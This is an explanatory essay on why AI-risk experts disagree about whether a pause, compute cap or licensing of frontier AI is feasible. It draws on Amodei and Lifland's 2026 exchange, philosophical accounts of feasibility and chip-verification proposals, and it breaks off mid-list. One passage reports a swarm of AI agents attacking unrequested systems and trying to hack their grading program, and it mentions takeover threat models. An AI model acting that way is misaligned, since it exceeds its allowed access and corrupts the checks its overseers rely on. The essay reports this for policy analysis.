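# Why experts who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about which policies are feasible

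## The dispute and the policies it concerns

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and company executives have proposed ways to slow or stop the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The mildest proposals would make companies wait before using a new model or have it tested first, while the strongest would halt development of these systems worldwide. Many people in this debate agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but disagree, often sharply, about which policies are feasible.

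At the end of 2026, two people who both want AI to advance more slowly disagreed publicly about whether to pause its development. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued for laws that would slow AI development, but wrote that pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wrote that AI research should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to signal seriousness to China, and that negotiators should then try very hard for an international deal. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and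 then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. The last two are reasons to think a pause is undesirable, but they don't show that it is infeasible. The first bears on feasibility only if we also assume that authoritarian states would refuse to pause too.

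Amodei supplied that premise a week later. In a post of 6 December, reported by The Express Tribune in *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he opposed any pause by the United States alone and put the chances of China joining a global one at "very low", adding "but we should try". Bradford Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) that Amodei would support a global freeze if it included China and outsiders could verify it. Together with the November essay, this suggests that he objects most to a one-sided pause. He and Lifland then disagree less than the two headlines suggest, since both would negotiate with China. Lifland would pause first and then negotiate, whereas Amodei would keep developing, more slowly, unless China agreed to stop.

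### The terms of the argument

Both men are writing about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term also extends to the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Building these models takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or in hours of running time on specialised chips.

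Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) describes a failure of alignment earlier that year, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

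Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then help to build better ones still. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a range from models writing code to filter training data, which they have done for years, to a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He does not think AI can do the latter yet, but thinks it may soon. In the introduction to an essay by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, the biggest question in the debate about slowing down is whether to curb this use of AI.

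### What the two sides agree on, and what they do not

Amodei and Lifland agree that catastrophe is a real possibility if AI development goes unchecked. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei raised the possibility of systems that threaten all of humanity and compared such systems to weaponizable nuclear materials. He wrote in September that self-improving AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Lifland's stated goal is to prevent "existentially dangerous" AI, meaning AI that could end or permanently disempower humanity, until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

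They also agree on a good deal of policy. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators, independent inspectors with roughly the access of an employee. Lifland also accepts that a government should be able to block a dangerous model, but with more reservations, because the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials would have to make contested judgment calls.

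Amodei and Lifland disagree about how large the danger is and how quickly care and time would reduce it. Amodei wrote of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small", and in September he estimated that even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align an AI far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives an illustration in which the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75% if development runs at full speed, and around 40% if the United States regulates well while staying ahead of China. The group offered these figures as an example and stressed its uncertainty, but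 40% under good regulation is far from "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complained that Amodei asserts the optimistic view more than he argues for it. The complaint has some force, though Lifland's estimate of "many years" is also a guess about research that nobody has done yet.

This disagreement about danger shapes the disagreement about feasibility. If a year or two of extra care is enough, the United States could perhaps take that time out of its lead over China without anyone else's agreement. Lifland reads Amodei as implying something like this, while noting that he does not say so outright (Amodei's own plan includes talks with China). The American lead is too short if safety needs many years, and safety then depends on whether an international deal with China is possible. Someone who expects a modest slowdown to suffice can therefore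 call a global halt infeasible without giving up much hope of safety. If Lifland came to the same conclusion, he would be ruling out what he sees as the main route to safety.

Some researchers reject the premise that Amodei and Lifland share. When Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might soon start improving itself, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called this a "hype train", as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. People who hold that view may oppose a pause mainly because they see no need for one, rather than because they doubt it is feasible.

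### Four kinds of policy

A moratorium, also called a halt or a pause, stops the development of more capable AI for a fixed time or until specified conditions are met. Existing models can stay in use. The AI Futures Project describes one way to enforce a moratorium, which is to require companies to use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers. This would leave no compute for training new models, but companies would still earn revenue. The group concedes that it would not stop all progress, since engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently and companies might stockpile data for later training. It treats this kind of moratorium as a stopgap until the government has more precise tools.

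A compute cap limits the amount of compute that a company may use for a training run or for AI research as a whole. In the same group's example of a cap on research, companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company could evade the cap by labeling ordinary research as safety research, and a regulator would struggle to tell the difference. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research under the safety label would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. If the share reserved for customers rises to 100%, the cap becomes a moratorium.

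Under licensing, a company may train or release an advanced model only with a regulator's approval. Amodei proposed something close to this in June 2026, based on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test any AI model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed. Licensing does not by itself slow AI development, because a company whose models pass quickly can continue at full speed. This is one reason the choice between licensing and a cap matters to people who want more time. Lifland sees more promise in capping research compute than in blocking models that cross a threshold of ability without matching safety measures.

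Pacing means slowing the arrival of more capable AI without stopping its development. Amodei specifies that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas the AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as a form of pacing. Amodei's narrower sense is used here because it keeps pacing distinct from a pause. He favours a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a markedly stronger new model to help build later ones. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could lengthen over time. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, under which only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier could assist AI research.

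### From the 2023 letter to the calls for a slowdown

The public argument about pausing dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter. Its signers, as quoted in The Conversation, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The laboratories carried on. In 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This objection, too, is about whether a pause was worthwhile and doesn't address whether the laboratories could have agreed to one.

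By August 2025, Dario Amodei's objection to a pause was that it was "just not possible", as he told the interviewer John Collison in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025). He said that geopolitical adversaries would build the technology anyway, and that he had found "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me" after proposing far milder measures. He wanted safety work that slowed AI only a little or not at all. He described the tradeoff as accepting economic growth of 9% instead of 10% and using the difference to buy insurance against the risks. A reader who reposted the interview pointed out that Anthropic had written in March 2023 that the world might need to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

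He came to believe during 2026 that more was achievable. In the June essay he recalled that safety advocates had long confined themselves to measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, which "felt like all that was possible". He now thought that public concern and clear evidence of risk had made policymakers unusually open to binding rules, and he cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Scientific American reported that Anthropic pledged the same month to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice.

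On 28 July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) likewise described tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI's statement on the letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more direct with reporters that week. He had already raised the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

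In September the leaders moved from asking for the option to slow down to asking for the slowdown itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He wrote that he had changed his mind because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, as AI took on more of the work of building AI, and because the OpenAI swarm had shown what misaligned agents might do. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, endorsed the plan.

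Others distrusted the source. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asked whether an industry should police itself, and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). That editorial matters for feasibility because a global agreement would need the Chinese government's consent.

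Between August 2025 and November 2026, Amodei went from wanting at most a slight slowdown to demanding a substantial one, while his view of a pause barely changed. The capital and the geopolitical rivals he had cited in 2025 were still there, but both his estimate of the danger and the number of powerful people who agreed with him had risen.

### Three questions inside "is it feasible?"

Amodei's demand for a verifiable freeze depends on whether anyone could check that companies and states were obeying. His embedded evaluators partly address this for domestic companies, but checking a foreign power is harder. A commentary from the National University of Singapore compares the task to nuclear arms control, whose inspection regimes took decades to build and still have significant gaps, and finds that states are far less willing today to accept the burdens of real verification.

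Rivals might not comply with an agreement even if inspections worked well. The signers of the July letter described each company and each country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The NUS commentary goes further and calls coordinated compliance "strategically irrational" for both the United States and China. Amodei's "very low" is a judgment about whether rivals would comply, and Lifland's proposal to pause first is meant to make compliance more likely by showing China that the United States is serious.

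Feasibility also depends on whether a government would adopt the policy and keep it. The AI Futures Project holds that the United States could require its companies to pace development today, with essentially no further preparation. That claim concerns what the government is able to do, and the trillions of dollars of opposing capital that Amodei describes are a reason to doubt that it would. A cap on American research might therefore be easy to check and need no foreign consent, but still fail in Congress. A global halt would have to overcome the obstacles of verification, foreign consent and domestic politics together.

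## What it means to call a policy feasible

Two people could agree on every fact about inspections, China and Congress and still disagree about whether a global halt is feasible, because they could mean different things by "feasible". One may mean that the laws of nature allow a halt, and the other that a halt will probably happen. Political philosophers have spent about two decades looking for a meaning between these.

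A policy is possible, in the broadest sense, if it breaks no law of logic or nature. This bar is so low that, as Nicholas Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical debate, it is possible for him to resolve the Israel-Palestine conflict single-handedly. A policy is probable if we should expect it to happen, but an improbable act can still be feasible. Southwood could easily do a chicken dance in front of his boss, though he almost certainly never will. A scenario is plausible if it fits what we know well enough to deserve attention, whether or not anyone could bring it about on purpose. A policy is desirable if it would be good to have, and some feasible policies are undesirable. For example, a parliament could abolish its country's speed limits within weeks, but doing so would be a bad idea.

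### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They propose two tests. An option fails the first if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of physics. The second compares options by how likely they are to succeed given soft constraints, such as the economic system, political institutions and culture, which make success less likely but don't rule it out.

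Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns these tests into statements about probability. For an outcome O and an action A that some person or organisation could take in the relevant period:

- O is feasible at all if P(O given A) is greater than zero for at least one such action.
- The degree to which O is feasible is P(O given the best such action).

She thinks the second statement is far more useful, since the first rules out almost nothing that anyone would seriously propose. Treating feasibility as a matter of degree also leaves room for judgment, because a very good outcome may be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely, while a trivial one may not be.

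Her definition separates how feasible an outcome is from how hard the action is. Betting all your money on black at a casino takes no effort, but the chance of doubling it is slightly under half. A man who stages his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may use up all his time and money, but staging it is within his power. By the same reasoning, a treaty is not infeasible just because it would take a decade of exhausting diplomacy.

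David Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that people routinely use "not feasible" for economic and institutional obstacles. When Nigeria's president, Goodluck Jonathan, said that 2017 was not feasible as a start date for African free trade, he did not mean that it would break a law of nature. The line between hard and soft constraints also moves. In *Justice can and should become a part of feasibility assessments*, Sevekari, Brown and colleagues note that new technology has removed limits on climate policy that once looked absolute, while delays in policymaking can make a climate goal unattainable. These criticisms weaken the case for the labels "hard" and "soft" more than the idea that feasibility comes in degrees, since a probability can fall close to zero for political reasons as well as physical ones.

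### "Won't" is not "can't"

Lawford-Smith's measure assumes that the agent tries. Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan had proposed a simple version of this conditional account in 2007, in which an outcome is feasible for someone who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. Southwood illustrates it with the Australian government, which is strongly inclined not to resettle refugees in Australia but would succeed if it tried. It could not eradicate recreational drugs however hard it tried.

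The best-known defence of this separation is David Estlund's *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011). He holds that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. In his example, Bill dumps his household rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and Estlund thinks it would be silly to excuse him, because he can stop but won't. Bill would have no better excuse if everybody were as selfish, since the same answer would apply to each person. A chief executive with the power to halt a company's training runs is in a similar position if the only obstacle is not wanting to.

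The hardest cases for the conditional account involve people who cannot try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and so cannot attempt to rescue someone drowning among harmless ones. On the conditional account the rescue is feasible for Phelps because he would succeed if he tried, which many people find wrong. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, argues that someone who makes a good-faith effort to overcome her reluctance, and fails, may have a real excuse. He also accuses Lawford-Smith of circular reasoning. She does not want a lack of motivation to excuse agents morally, so she assumes that they try, but whether it excuses them is the point in dispute. Estlund defends his distinction in *Reply to Wiens* (2015).

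Much of this dispute is about who deserves blame, and a government can choose a policy without settling that question. Even Estlund accepts that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. People's unwillingness to act may not excuse them, but everyone else still has to take it into account when planning.

### Resources and deliberation

Wiens's own account adapts an idea from economics, the production possibility frontier, which marks the combinations of goods an economy could produce with its labour, capital and materials. Wiens adds technology, institutions and motivation to these resources. On this account, a state of affairs is feasible only if we could meet all its requirements at once with the resources we have or could build up. For example, a government might have enough political capital to pass a domestic compute cap or to ratify a treaty,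 but not to do both.

Because motivation counts as a resource, this account can explain why well-meaning leaders fail to cooperate. Each may want to cooperate but hold back because they aren't assured that the others will. Wiens suggests that economic cooperation between the two world wars broke down this way.

The main weakness of Wiens's condition is that it is necessary but not sufficient, as he admits. Nothing about our resources prevents one person from winning ten lotteries in a day, but nobody would call that feasible. Wiens also doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. If he is right, unqualified claims about what governments could never agree to over the next twenty years have very little support.

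Southwood argues in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that people use the word "feasible" to pick out the actions worth deliberating about. A minister who accepts that a global halt is infeasible drops it from the list of options before comparing it with alternatives such as licensing. This makes a mistaken verdict of "infeasible" hard to correct.

Southwood's account handles the jellyfish problem well. He describes Alarice, a concert pianist so averse to *Chopsticks* that she cannot decide to play it. Deliberating about it would be pointless for her, so playing it is infeasible. One can object that the account is empty because it describes the function of the word "feasible" without settling which policies qualify. Southwood replies that this function itself excludes flukes and admits extremely demanding actions. The reply is fair but helps little in the AI dispute, because two officials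 who disagree about whether a treaty is feasible will probably also disagree about whether it deserves deliberation.

### Feasible for whom, by when and at what cost

On all these accounts, a claim such as "a global halt is feasible" is incomplete because it doesn't specify who would act. Lawford-Smith compares two agents who might want more North Koreans to emigrate to Australia. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving, but not very feasible for Australia to take in the emigrants, because Kim would have to lift the restrictions first. When we ask what is feasible for one agent, we assume that this agent tries and count everyone else's likely behaviour among the obstacles.

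The feasibility of halting frontier training by the end of 2028 depends on who is trying to do it, as these invented figures illustrate. For the US government, China's response is one of the obstacles. If there is only a 10% chance that China would accept even the best American offer, the halt is at most 10% feasible for Washington. For the two governments acting together, we assume that both try, so the remaining obstacles are cheating and third countries, and the figure might be 70%. For a single campaigner, it might be a tiny fraction of 1%, and all three figures could be correct at the same time.

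The deadline matters because agents can acquire abilities. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class and speak it later. A government with no trained inspectors could not police a halt next month, though it might be able to in three years.

Anyone judging a policy's feasibility also needs to state which downsides are acceptable, since people often judge a version with fewer downsides than the one proposed. Southwood gives the example of someone who calls a carbon-neutral economy infeasible because it can't be achieved without higher petrol prices. He calls this error substantive slippage. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by concluding that a halt is infeasible because any halt would lose investors money.

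### Two numbers behind one verdict

The conditional account suggests a way to split a forecast into parts:

P(adopted) = P(serious attempt) × P(success given the attempt) + the small chance of adoption without an attempt

A serious attempt here means that governments with the power to adopt the policy spend real money and political capital on it. Under a looser definition that counted speeches, attempts would be common and nearly all would fail.

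Suppose a serious attempt to adopt a policy has a 5% chance of happening and a 60% chance of succeeding if it does. The chance of adoption by this route is 3%. Adoption without a serious attempt, perhaps through a little-noticed clause in a large budget bill, might add a tenth of a percentage point. One expert reports the 3% and calls the policy infeasible, while another reports the 60% and calls it feasible. They disagree only about what "feasible" means, and they could find this out by asking each other for both numbers.

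Experts can also make the same forecast for different reasons. A third expert might put the chance of an attempt at 0.6 and the chance of success at 0.05. That gives 3%, the same as the first expert's forecast, and both would say "infeasible". But if the first is right, raising the chance of an attempt by ten percentage points makes adoption six points more likely. If the third is right, the same increase adds only half a point, and effort would be better spent on finding a policy that works. A single probability leaves out this difference, which matters most for deciding what to do next.

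The two factors also influence each other, since leaders are more willing to attempt what they expect to succeed.

### Three hard cases

Abolishing the US electoral college would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. No hard constraint rules this out. If the agent is all the legislators in Congress and the states together, the conditional account makes abolition almost perfectly feasible, because the amendment would pass if they all tried to pass it. This is true but doesn't help a reformer, because the legislators' reluctance is the whole obstacle. If the agent is Congress alone, the states' reluctance lowers the feasibility, since 13 states can block the amendment. If the agent is the reformer, the feasibility is close to zero. Wiens would ask whether reformers could build enough support in enough states,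 and over what period. His question fits the case best, though it is also the hardest to answer. Electing presidents by popular vote may still be feasible without abolishing the college, because states could agree to give their electors to the winner of the national vote.

If the heads of four frontier companies could each stop their own training runs, and the four counted as one agent, a pause at those companies would be nearly certain to succeed once they tried. But Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some procedure for deciding together, as a fruit-pickers' union does and people who happen to live near the same vineyard do not. Four rivals with no common forum look more like the neighbours, so each head must treat the other three as part of the circumstances. If each of the others would independently join with a probability of one half, the chance that all three do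 is 12.5%. The pause is therefore 12.5% feasible for each head, although it would be nearly 100% feasible for the four as a single agent.

Philosophers have noticed this gap. Zofia Stemplowska, in *Feasibility* (2016), argues that some collective actions that seem feasible are not, and revises the conditional account to exclude them. Southwood treats an action as infeasible for a group that has no way to make a joint decision, but adds that starting to deliberate can change the group's circumstances. The second point matters a lot for four people who could arrange a call. The law would still limit what the four can do alone, though a willing government could remove that limit. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

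Suppose a treaty is unlikely unless a serious AI disaster happens first, and the chance of such a disaster in the next ten years is 10%. After a disaster, governments would attempt a treaty half the time, and 60% of those attempts would succeed. Without a disaster, they would attempt one only 1% of the time, and 5% of those attempts would succeed. Overall, the chance of an attempt is 5.9% and about 52% of attempts succeed, so the chance of a treaty is again about 3%.

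A government that opened treaty talks tomorrow would have a 5% chance of success. Telling it that a treaty has a 52% chance if it tries would be a mistake, because most of the attempts behind that figure take place after a disaster has weakened the opposition. Lawford-Smith allows for this kind of problem in a footnote, saying that her conditional probabilities might need to be replaced by counterfactuals, which concern what would happen if the agent acted. The 5% figure is the right one for deciding whether to open talks now, and the 60% figure for deciding whether to draft a treaty and keep it ready, as long as the disaster leaves governments able to negotiate.

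### How desirability gets into the verdict

Slippage is one of three common errors Southwood identifies in judging feasibility. Another is calling a policy infeasible because it is unlikely, an error the two-factor formula helps expose. The third is calling a policy infeasible because it is wrong.

Some philosophers define a feasible policy as one we can achieve without undue costs, including moral ones. Southwood objects that it always makes sense to reply, "It would be terribly costly, but could we do it?" The answer matters when every alternative is even more costly. He and Matthew Lindauer also found that people's reluctance to call costly proposals feasible can disappear once someone makes the costs explicit. Perhaps people say "infeasible" to mean "not worth it" when they haven't had a chance to say that separately.

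Judgments about whether a policy is useful can be confused with judgments about whether it is feasible. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause on the grounds that nobody could have used the time well. If he was right, a six-month pause would have been a waste, but the laboratories could still have taken one by not starting their next training runs. Leaders who see no point in a pause will not attempt one, so the probability of a pause is low. An observer who looks only at that probability may conclude that a pause is infeasible, even though nobody has shown that an attempt would fail.

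Amodei did not take that last step himself. The distinction still matters for reading him, because by his own account his old objection no longer applies. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If his objection had been about feasibility, better research material would not have resolved it.

One can test whether an objection to a pause is about feasibility by supposing that the pause would have been enormously valuable. The complaint about wasted time would then no longer apply, but the obstacles Amodei named in 2025, rival states and trillions of dollars of opposing capital, might remain. Those obstacles are therefore reasons to doubt that a pause is feasible.

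Desirability has one legitimate bearing on feasibility, which is that people may resist a bad policy. Sevekari and colleagues point to France, where a carbon tax and rising fuel prices set off the Yellow Vest protests among people who already felt unfairly treated. An unjust policy can be less feasible because it is unjust, but anyone who claims this should be able to name who will resist and how. Wiens keeps moral judgments out of his definition for a related reason, which is to make clear whether an argument rests on feasibility or desirability.

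Supporters of a halt can make the reverse mistake. They may conclude that governments must be able to agree on a halt because they believe nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. Lawford-Smith's view gives them a better argument, because they can concede that the odds are poor and still recommend trying.

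## Whether a halt or a compute cap could be checked

If governments tried to halt frontier AI, each would want proof that the others had stopped. Research ideas leave little trace, and a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Chips are much easier to find and count, so nearly every detailed plan for a halt or a cap starts with them.

### Why compute is the usual handle

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a key machine for printing the most advanced ones. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each machine weighs 200 tons, and a technically advanced country would probably need over a decade to replicate the supply chain. China is trying to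 do so, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reports that assessments of its progress range from "generations behind" in some key steps to near parity with recent Western designs.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. One AI chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much as a small city. Such a site gives off heat and usually needs large transmission lines, so intelligence services can find it by satellite.

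Some governments have already based rules on compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on companies' own figures, and Ansari found that neither included an independent technical way to check them. Governments would also have to agree on how to count compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities create loopholes that can undermine a threshold.

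### A draft agreement, step by step

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its researchers drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would have a veto. The researchers describe many of the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

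The treaty would first limit training, banning any run above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the ban slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

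Each government would then have 120 days to locate every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it, and bring it into a facility open to inspection. The H100 is an AI chip made by NVIDIA, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors at the factories would track new chips.

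The plan looks most optimistic in its proposal to find and collect chips. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They still set the limit at 16 chips, and admit that enforcing it is likely to be challenging. The deadline is also tight, because some countries might have to build new data centres to hold the chips they collect.

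Inspectors would also check what the registered chips were doing. At first they would work in person, using cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic, and they could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model) does, so slower cables could restrict a data centre to inference. If inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

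Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The search for chips could also be staged. Countries might declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 over the next thirty, so that the number of sites to check grew with inspectors' ability to check them. The test-ban treaty of 1963 likewise left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. But a slower schedule gives a dishonest government more time to cheat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which countries first build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, and may later use it for a global halt. A government could support the off switch while doubting that a halt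 is necessary.

### How researchers rate the parts

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the most detailed ratings of these checks. They rate a mechanism's feasibility "high" if they know of no major technological hurdle, "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year, and "low" if it is a very difficult technical project or particularly intractable politically. They also estimate how long each mechanism would take to design and put in place.

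In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) use the same three words to rate how ready each of 35 measures is now. They rate 15 high, 12 medium and 8 low, which they define as not having even a working prototype.

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table compares the three sets of ratings for four important measures.

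| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | High, under 1 year | High | Currently deployable |
| Registering chips or tracking shipments | High, under 1 year | High | Near-term |
| Chips that report their own location | High, 2–4 years | Low | Near-term for simple versions, otherwise requires research |
| Tamper-proof monitors attached to chips | Medium, 2–5 years | Low | Requires research |

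The third row shows how much a rating depends on its definition. Scher contributed to both MIRI papers, but one rates location reporting "high" and the other rates it "low". The ratings are compatible because the first is about whether engineers could build the system if governments backed them, and the second is about whether it exists. Quoting only one rating would therefore be misleading.

In their ratings, Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments everywhere want to control AI about as much as the United States wanted to prevent terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expect many of the mechanisms to take thousands of people to implement, but treat this as easy, given enough political will. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and have low confidence in most of their estimates, which they made quickly.

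In the earlier formula for the chance of adoption, these ratings bear only on the chance of success given a serious attempt. A "high" rating for chip registration is compatible with a tiny chance that China and the United States ever exchange registers. The assumption also affects the technical estimates. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful largely because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. If a chip cannot securely report what it is doing, an inspector can monitor it on site. But a government has to let the inspector in, so an agreement needs more political will when the technology is less mature.

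All three studies conclude that governments could inspect data centres now and that secure monitoring hardware is years away. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be, because two come from MIRI, which wants a halt, and Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues as evidence that inspections are ready. Ansari also acknowledges that the grades are one author's reading of the literature rather than a formal survey of experts. Still, the technical case for inspection is simple, and people who want a halt have little reason to understate how ready their preferred tools are.

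Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. These include meters on chips that count operations and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. The most speculative mechanism would prevent a large training run from starting until several governments had approved it with digital keys. Ansari thinks it may be enough for tampering with such hardware to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as with nuclear inspections, even if the hardware isn't tamper-proof.

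These gaps are more serious for a cap than for a complete shutdown. To enforce a cap, inspectors have to distinguish forbidden from permitted work on the same chips, whereas an idle data centre is easy to recognise. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a blogger who does not claim expertise, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. A halt may therefore be technically feasible now, but only in a form that also cuts off much of today's use of AI, which would make political support much harder to win.

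Barnett and colleagues describe another blunt option, stopping the production of new AI chips. Chip factories are large and few, so rival states could easily check for themselves that production had stopped, without inspecting anyone's computations. But companies would keep the chips they already have, and the number of those chips grows every year. Barnett and colleagues expected the world's stock of AI compute to increase tenfold in two years.

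### Checking how companies divide their compute

To enforce the AI Futures Project's cap on research compute, inspectors would need to know how each company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system of verified disclosure with four steps:

1. The company logs every job that its chips run, with details such as who started it, how long it took and which model or data it used.
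2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI and human reviewers. Work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research even if it also improves safety.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category.
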